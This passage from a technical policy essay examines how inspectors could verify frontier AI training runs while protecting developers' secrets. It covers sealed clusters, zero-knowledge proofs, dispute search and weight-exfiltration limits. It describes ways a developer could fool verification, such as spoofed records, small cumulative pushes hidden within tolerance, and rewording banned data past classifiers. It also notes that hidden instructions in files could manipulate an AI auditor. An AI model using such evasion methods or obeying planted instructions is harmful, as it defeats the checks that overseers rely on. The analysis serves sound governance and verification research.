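| List of 100 data sources and their shares | 1 KB | 8 seconds |

The weights would take about 16 years to leak even if a thief compressed them to a sixteenth of that size, and the model would be obsolete long before then. The recipe, by contrast, would leak before anyone noticed a problem.

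Rollouts are of intermediate value. Suppose the original cluster took ten seconds per step and the inspector's machine is 1% as fast. Replaying 1,000 steps would take about 12 days, long enough for one late batch of rollouts to leak. In experiments by Sheng and colleagues, one such batch was enough to pass on most of what a small model had learned from reinforcement learning.

If Amodei's $100 million secret filled the whole 10 KB recipe, it would be worth $10,000 per byte. Weights worth $500 million would be worth $0.0005 per byte.

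### Commercial value and security value

An item has commercial value if a competitor could use it to save money or win customers. It has security value if someone could use it to attack, spy or learn about a state's capabilities. The two often differ. A grader that checks whether a model has built a good shopping website is worth money to a competitor but is of little interest to an army. The parallel layout is of limited use to a competitor with different chips, but it could help a foreign government assess a state's chips.

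A state that stole the weights of a model good at finding software flaws could use it to hack other countries' systems and to find and fix weaknesses in its own. If the checkpoint is a base model, it also has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Amodei estimated in 2025 that, without safeguards, a model able to guide unskilled people through making biological or chemical weapons could raise the number of people capable of making them from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

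Scher and Thiergart expect that in some of the situations where states would want to verify each other's AI work, a future model's weights and architecture would be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. The security value of such a model would probably matter far more than its commercial value.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that theft by a rival superpower may be less dangerous than a public release of weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A release would be irreversible and would reach terrorists as well as governments. If that is right, a developer should worry about whether the inspector's government will store the weights securely, as well as whether it will use them.

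The next table ranks the items for four kinds of recipient. Like the ratings above, these rankings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Recipient | Most valuable items | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company with a comparable model and cluster | Architecture, data mixture, environments and graders | It can use them in its next run, whereas selling a stolen model openly would invite lawsuits |
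| Developer with far fewer chips | Weights and late rollouts | They contain the results of computation it cannot afford |
| Rival state | Weights, then architecture and data mixture, then parallel layout | It can use the model in secret, pass the insights to its own companies and assess the other side's chips |
| Small criminal or terrorist group | Weights | It can use them without training a model |

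The optimizer state, the hyperparameter schedules and the kernels usually rank low for all four.

### Could rivals get the same things without a replay?

Much of what a package contains may be worth less than developers say, because rivals can get it in other ways. Some of it probably appears in the designs that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish.

Rivals also rediscover methods that have not been published. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeated cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and sells the resulting model, then others work out the method and catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program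 for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Companies can also distil a rival's model by training on its answers. Epoch AI cites a case in which about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, a quarter of the text in one segment of the hypothetical run. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. A rival can therefore obtain something like the late rollouts by paying for access to a model, but only once the developer has released it.

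Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can close a large gap in computation. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. A developer that learns of a new technique still has to make it work and run its own training, which might take three months, during which the leader moves on. Leading companies also copy from smaller ones. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

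If computation decides who leads, a leaked recipe matters less, but the tested settings in a replay package could still save a rival some experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read published research and study their rivals' products, so published ideas evidently leave a lot of testing to do.

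The items that rivals cannot observe are probably worth the most, because they are harder to copy. Rivals can see that a model reasons step by step before it answers, and they soon try to copy that, but they cannot see which web pages a filter removed, how a grader treats partly correct work, or which small change stopped a run from becoming unstable.

### Should these secrets stay secret?

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends publishing almost all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs immediately. The weights, a significant part of the training data and a few other items, including some hyperparameters, would stay inside guarded data centres. The plan supplements Plan A, an agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI.

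The main argument for the proposal is that governments would regulate AI better if independent experts could examine the evidence. Officials who want technical advice about the newest systems now have to ask the companies they are trying to regulate. Openness would also make it harder for a company to train a hidden loyalty into a model, and would weaken the incentive to race for new algorithms, since competitors would see them at once.

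The AI Futures Project also doubts that secrecy would work. It compares three arrangements and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under each.

| Arrangement | Estimated share leaked |
|---|---|
| Publish almost everything | 67% |
| Keep research inside a guarded site that researchers can leave | 47% |
| Keep researchers and auditors on site with no outside communication | 14% |

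By these estimates, a guarded site would hold back only about 20 percentage points more than full publication. Doing much better would require researchers to live almost like prisoners. The project calls the numbers very rough and says its members are not security experts.

For the weights, the plan would instead limit all data leaving the research data centres to about 1 megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. The limit alone would not be enough, because 1 TB of weights could leave in under 12 days. The plan would therefore rely heavily on someone noticing weights hidden in the published data.

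Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, supports the idea from experience. When METR assessed the risks of frontier companies' models, it had to justify each question in advance and could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail. But the researcher thinks full openness would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and that a more limited system of outside audits is more likely.

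A reader's comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the plan may be wrong to assume that newly published techniques will not make existing open-weight models dangerous. RAND's analysis gives this worry some support, because techniques for improving a model after its main training are often cheap, so a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, suggests that governments may need to restrict the publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets, and describes protecting these secrets as more neglected than protecting weights.

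Plan A's case for openness also depends on the rest of the agreement, which would limit how fast both countries develop AI. Without those limits, a developer that published its methods would help its competitors race ahead. Under the agreement, most of the small items in a replay package would already be public, and the remaining secrets would mainly be the weights, the optimizer state and the training data. A slow connection protects all of these well except for the data mixture.

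## How much can be withheld without breaking the replay?

A developer can withhold an item by leaving it out of the replay, or by letting a machine use it where no person can see it. The replay does not need the filtering code, the source code of the kernels, or the settings and batches for unopened steps. It can also omit the compiled kernels and the parallel layout if the inspector accepts a match within a tolerance, and the optimizer state if the developer opens enough extra batches to rebuild it. But every replay needs the starting weights, the segment's batches and the step function, which include most of what rivals want, so the developer can protect these only by hiding them from people while a machine uses them.

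Researchers have proposed several arrangements for doing this. They differ in who controls the machine and how much information leaves it, and each leaves something the inspector can't check.

### A sealed cluster that reports pass or fail

Shavit describes a possible inspection on his jointly trusted cluster. The developer hands over the hashes of its record and may also have to report how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the inspector can decide which segments look suspicious.

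The inspector physically examines a sample of the chips and chooses the segments to replay. Each chip holds only a piece of the model, so after a replay the cluster takes the matching piece of its result and compares it with the piece the chip's firmware recorded during training. If the two are close enough, the cluster outputs "passed". Otherwise it outputs "failed", and an investigation begins.

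The developer also has to trust that the cluster keeps no data afterwards. Shavit suggests building one cluster for each type of AI chip and expects they could be difficult to maintain. A smaller cluster might be enough if the developer did more of the work. For example, the inspector could ask for extra checkpoints within a segment, with loss falling steadily from one to the next. The developer should be able to recompute these only if the record is genuine, and the cluster would only have to check them.

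The inspector sees the verdict, the hashes and perhaps the distances between checkpoints, but can't browse the files. A program reports only what its author thought to test for, so it might miss something a person looking through the batches would notice, such as strange strings of numbers in many of them. Shavit suggests that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for nuclear activity. The developer would have to commit to its record without knowing these tests, so it couldn't prepare a spoof for each of them.

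If the tests are secret, the developer cannot tell what their output might reveal. Limiting each test to a yes-or-no answer would help. The 10 KB recipe from the previous section contains 80,000 bits, so 100 such answers could reveal at most about 0.125% of it. But a few well-chosen questions can still reveal important details, since ten answers are enough to identify one design among 1,024 candidates.

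The alternative is for both sides to read every program before it runs. In a demonstration described in Lawfare, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how several parties could inspect code together and then run it on private data that none of them wanted to reveal to the others. Joint review would protect the developer better, but a dishonest developer would know exactly which tests its spoof had to pass.

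### Replay inside the developer's data centre

Rival states may never agree on a chip that both trust. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for inspecting nuclear warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya makes this point in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* and proposes to avoid needing such a chip.

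His design puts three small computer systems in a sealed room inside the developer's facility. The developer trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The systems come from separate suppliers, receive identical files and run the same check. A verdict leaves the room only if all three results match.

The evidence comes from devices that the inspector places on the data centre's network cables. They hash the traffic and send out only the hashes. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the devices are sending nothing else. When the inspector challenges some of the hashes, the developer loads the matching data into the sealed room, along with the weights and everything else the replay needs. People never see these files, but the inspector's computer works on them directly.

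The design has to keep that computer from leaking information. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the computer sends. A relay under the developer's control retransmits each message with altered timing, so the computer cannot hide information in the timing of its signals. If a check finds no problem, only the hashes that the inspector had already chosen leave the room. The computer could still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because the resulting disagreement conveys information. Cankaya therefore proposes a limit on such faults and warns that even a few leaked bits could matter.

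In one part of the design, withholding information makes the check stronger. The trusted computers may be too simple to run a large model quickly, so they can send the work to a fast, untrusted chip. They give this chip the inputs but not the developer's declared result, so a compromised chip can't copy that result and has to do the calculation.

The hashes alone do not show the inspector what kind of data they cover. The developer can label them, for example as a file download or an answer to a user. The labels reveal a little about the data centre's work but help the inspector choose useful checks. Without labels, the inspector has to challenge long stretches of traffic in the hope that they contain complete files.

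Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks readers to find its weaknesses. The design is easier to apply to text generation than to training. To cover a training run, the devices could either surround the entire cluster or record the gradients passing between servers, though they might have to sample the gradients because there is so much data.

Secrecy also depends on the checks succeeding. When a replay fails, the two sides need to find out whether the developer cheated or a machine malfunctioned, and Cankaya expects them to agree beforehand on how to disclose more in stages. Failures without cheating could be common. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) estimate that AI chips silently corrupt a result about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. At that rate, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have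 100 to 1,000 such errors.

A segment covering 1% of that run would contain between one and ten errors on average. If each error changed the training state, most honest segments of this length would fail a bitwise match. A replay of one step out of 100,000 would include an error at most about 1% of the time. Short segments therefore make an honest developer less likely to have to open more files, but they require it to save more training states. A dishonest developer might also try to pass off its changes as random errors.

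A developer could keep its data off the inspector's computer entirely by running the replay on its own equipment. The inspector then cannot be sure which program ran, but could still limit how much data and computation went into each result. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a check of this kind to show that a data centre did no frontier training. Anyone with the fixed weights and code can reproduce a model's answer from a small input with modest computation. For the hypothetical 1-trillion-weight model, a prompt of a million tokens is about 3 MB, while a training step needs 12 TB of training state, about 4 million times as much.

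A limit between these two sizes would rule out frontier training while still letting the model answer users. This arrangement keeps nearly everything secret, but it can't show whether a permitted training run followed its rules.

### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince the inspector that a computation on secret inputs gave a particular result, without revealing the inputs, so the inspector's machines don't have to handle the weights or the data.

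*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof of training that hides the training examples, gradients and optimizer state. It reveals hashes, some overall limits and whether the training followed the agreed policy. But according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), proofs of training generally do not hide the training procedure, because the public part of the proof contains it. A developer using such a proof would protect its data but publish its architecture and update rule.

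Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to hide the procedure too. The developer writes a specification that lists every operation in a training step, with its dimensions and number formats. The inspector sees only the specification's hash. A public program reads the specification inside the proof and checks the operations, so the same program works for any model. They expect the inspector to be able to infer little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

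Before training, the developer commits to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The inspector then chooses some data at random, and the developer proves that it carried out one complete step on that data. During the run, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between servers so that the developer cannot invent a run.

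When the inspector challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips and proves that a random sample of the numbers is correct. The proposed sample is 4,605 numbers from each matrix multiplication. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the sample has a 37% chance of including one.

The table gives the estimated cost of challenges to a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion weights. The times assume that 1,024 GPUs work on the proof, and the costs assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

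| What the developer proves | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A complete step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

If a $100 million run takes 100,000 steps, the average step costs $1,000, and proving one completely would cost about 14 times as much as computing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 challenges to single operations, several hundred to layers or groups of layers, and only ten to complete steps. Together these would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. Baker and colleagues had reported that zero-knowledge proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. The new estimate is much lower mainly because the proof checks only about one in 82,000 of the arithmetic operations.

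The estimate is optimistic in at least one respect, because it is based on a step of 2,048 tokens and a batch in the hypothetical run has about 8,000 times as many. An inspector could take the same number of samples from the whole batch, but would then have weaker evidence about any one chip's share of it.

Slower training would also add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of the run. Most of this comes from using deterministic kernels, which give the same result every time. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, these kernels slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. The slowdown could be larger for developers who train on much longer sequences. The estimate also leaves out runs that split a single matrix multiplication among the chips in a server. Making the data exchange between those chips deterministic with existing software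 cuts the connection's speed by at least 64%, so developers would need a new kernel for it.

The proofs researchers have produced are much more limited. Cankaya notes that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens. Another, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds to prove one step of a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. Both replace the chips' arithmetic with whole-number calculations, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one that took place.

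No one has yet proved a complete training step of a language model in the chips' own number formats. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are aiming for just one million weights in their first demonstration, which they call the riskiest part of their plan. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for specialised verification chips. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats progress beyond toy training runs as a future goal. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that even proving a frontier model's output is orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use.

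High costs matter less if the inspector needs only a small sample. Cankaya calculates that if 300 randomly chosen records all pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are false.

The plan also covers only pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, like those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, as well as reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres.

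A proof would show that the developer followed its secret specification but not that the specification described real training. For example, the specification might include a loss function that pulls the weights towards a model hidden in the data. The specification allows only certain types of operation, which makes this harder but may not rule it out. The public program could also reject suspicious specifications if its authors had anticipated the trick.

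### Opening a single disputed operation

*Verde*, the scheme for settling disputes between contractors, reduces what a referee must examine. Suppose two contractors perform the same training and get different results. The referee asks both for hashes of their training states halfway through. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half, and if not, it began in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until only one step remains, then searches the operations within that step in the same way.

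For a segment of 1,000 steps with a million operations each, about 30 rounds are enough. The referee then recomputes one operation and sees which contractor was wrong. If that operation multiplies by an 8,000-by-8,000 weight matrix, the referee has to see the operation's other inputs and 256 MB of weights, about 0.006% of the hypothetical model.

The search finds a disagreement wherever it begins, whereas random checks could easily miss it. If one of the segment's billion operations is false, 10,000 random challenges would have a 0.001% chance of hitting it. But the search works only if a second party has also computed the whole segment, so that party has to hold the complete replay package. At least one of the two has to be honest. Both need identical arithmetic, because otherwise the search may end at a harmless rounding difference.

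An inspector could combine this search with Cankaya's sealed room. If the three computer systems produced different results, they could find the disputed operation among themselves and release only that one for people to examine. The inspector would still need to know where that operation belongs in the training step, which could reveal part of the architecture even if most of the weights stayed hidden.

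### What secrecy costs the inspector

If nobody may read the step function, the developer has more room for spoofs like the one with the hidden target weights, even if the code has the gradient-descent structure that Baker and colleagues want to require.

A wide tolerance also makes it easier for a developer to cheat, even if the code is legitimate. Suppose the inspector accepts any result that differs from the declared one by up to 5% of the distance the weights moved during the segment. The developer could push the weights by almost that limit in a direction of its choice in every segment. Each replay would pass, because it starts from a declared checkpoint that already includes the earlier pushes. Over 100 segments that moved the weights equally far, pushes in the same direction would add up to nearly five segments' worth of movement. It is unclear how much useful hidden training would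 fit within this margin.

Checking intermediate results leaves less room for both kinds of cheating but needs much more data. Recomputing one number in a matrix multiplication requires a whole column of the weight matrix. In the design for Llama 3.1 405B, checking the sample of 4,605 numbers would require about a quarter of the 16,384 columns in a typical matrix. A zero-knowledge proof would keep these columns secret, but an inspector who did the same check without one would receive about a quarter of every matrix checked.

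Gradients could reveal the training text too. A complete frontier batch is too large for the text-recovery attack in *DAGER*, but a single chip's share might not be. If that share has 2,048 tokens and the model has 16,384 dimensions, the gradient would meet the attack's main condition. A developer that keeps its batches hidden therefore has to hide each chip's gradients as well.

Monitoring the connections between chips would collect even more information, including partial results and gradients that a replay package normally leaves out. Baker and colleagues list this as one of six possible layers of verification, but the method for analysing the traffic does not exist yet. It would have to confirm that a cluster did only the declared work, using the data that chips exchange, including kernels.

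Some of the other layers Baker and colleagues describe need no access to the developer's files. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work could expose a spoof designed to pass the technical checks. They consider the first two fairly simple to set up, but how well these work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. An inspector who accepts more secrecy in the replay would have to rely more on these sources.

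### What each rule requires

An inspector usually needs to examine only some of the items to tell whether a run followed a rule. The table applies this to Shavit's four types of rule. Its entries are judgements based on the methods above and assume that a replay or a proof has linked the items to the run.

| Rule | Items to examine | Who or what examines them | What people need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
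| Limit on total computation | Number of steps, and the batch size, sequence length and active weights at each | A program in a sealed machine, or a counter inside a proof | The total, or whether it is within the limit |
| Ban on certain data | Random batches from the entire run, plus the tokenizer | A classifier or an AI auditor, and people for disputed documents | The share flagged and a few examples |
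| Capability threshold | Final weights, architecture, tokenizer and the model's answers | A test program in a sealed machine | The score, or whether it exceeds the threshold |
| Limit on the share of reinforcement learning | The loss function and source of the data at steps sampled from the entire run | A program or an AI auditor that reads the code and data | The share of sampled steps |

None of these rules requires anyone to study the optimizer state, the kernels or the exact parallel layout. They are needed only for the replay, so a machine can use them without reporting anything about them.

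A limit on computation is the easiest of the four to check in secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a counter that the proof updates at every step:

F_total(t) = F_total(t − 1) + F_step(t)

F_step(t) is the computation in step t, which the program works out from the hidden specification. The proof fails if the total exceeds the declared limit. To check for extra data, the inspector challenges the developer to show that the batches in randomly chosen steps came from the committed dataset. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would fail, and seven challenges would have a 99% chance of finding one. If it used 10% more, the inspector would need 49 challenges for the same chance. Checking a compute limit this way would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, not counting the cost of slower training.

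A ban on certain data is harder to enforce, because somebody has to define what counts as a violation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest running a public classifier on a random sample of documents inside the proof. By a standard statistical bound, a sample of about 15,000 documents is enough to be 95% confident that the true share of flagged documents is at most one percentage point higher than the share in the sample. With a 13-billion-weight classifier and 2,048 tokens per document, proving all the classifications at zkLLM's speed would take about 3,300 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what a frontier run uses. But a sample can miss a small collection of banned documents, and a developer could rewrite banned material until the classifier no longer recognised it.

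An AI auditor could allow more flexible questions. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model in protected hardware reads private files and answers the inspector's true-or-false questions. The paper reports testing a prototype on research materials from academic conferences, which are much smaller than a training dataset. One version sends some of the data to an outside company's model, so the AI developer would have to trust that company. Cankaya also points out that hidden instructions in a file could manipulate the auditor, and that the protected hardware comes from commercial suppliers that rival states may not trust.

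An inspector can test whether a model exceeds a capability threshold by running the finished model on the test questions, without a replay. The replay helps show that the tested model came from the declared run. A zero-knowledge proof could also certify the score. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the work needed to prove that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed result does not depend on how many steps the training took. But *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof of this kind for language models, makes the architecture public. A developer that wants to keep its architecture secret would be better off with a sealed test machine.

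To enforce a limit on reinforcement learning, the inspector has to know what kind of training took place at each sampled step. If 10% of steps were reinforcement learning, a random sample of 300 would typically give an estimate within about two percentage points. But the loss function may not be enough to identify the kind of training. Experiments by Sheng and colleagues suggest that a developer could get much of the same benefit by saving rollouts and training on them as ordinary text. A replay would show normal training on text, so the inspector would also need to know where the text came from, which the replay package doesn't include.

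Shavit also suggests combining rules. For example, a model that had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code might have to stay below an agreed score on a test. Enforcing this would require examining the settings, the rollouts, the computation in each stage and the final weights. A sealed machine could still report only a yes or no, but both sides would first have to agree on a program that decides which rollouts count as writing code.
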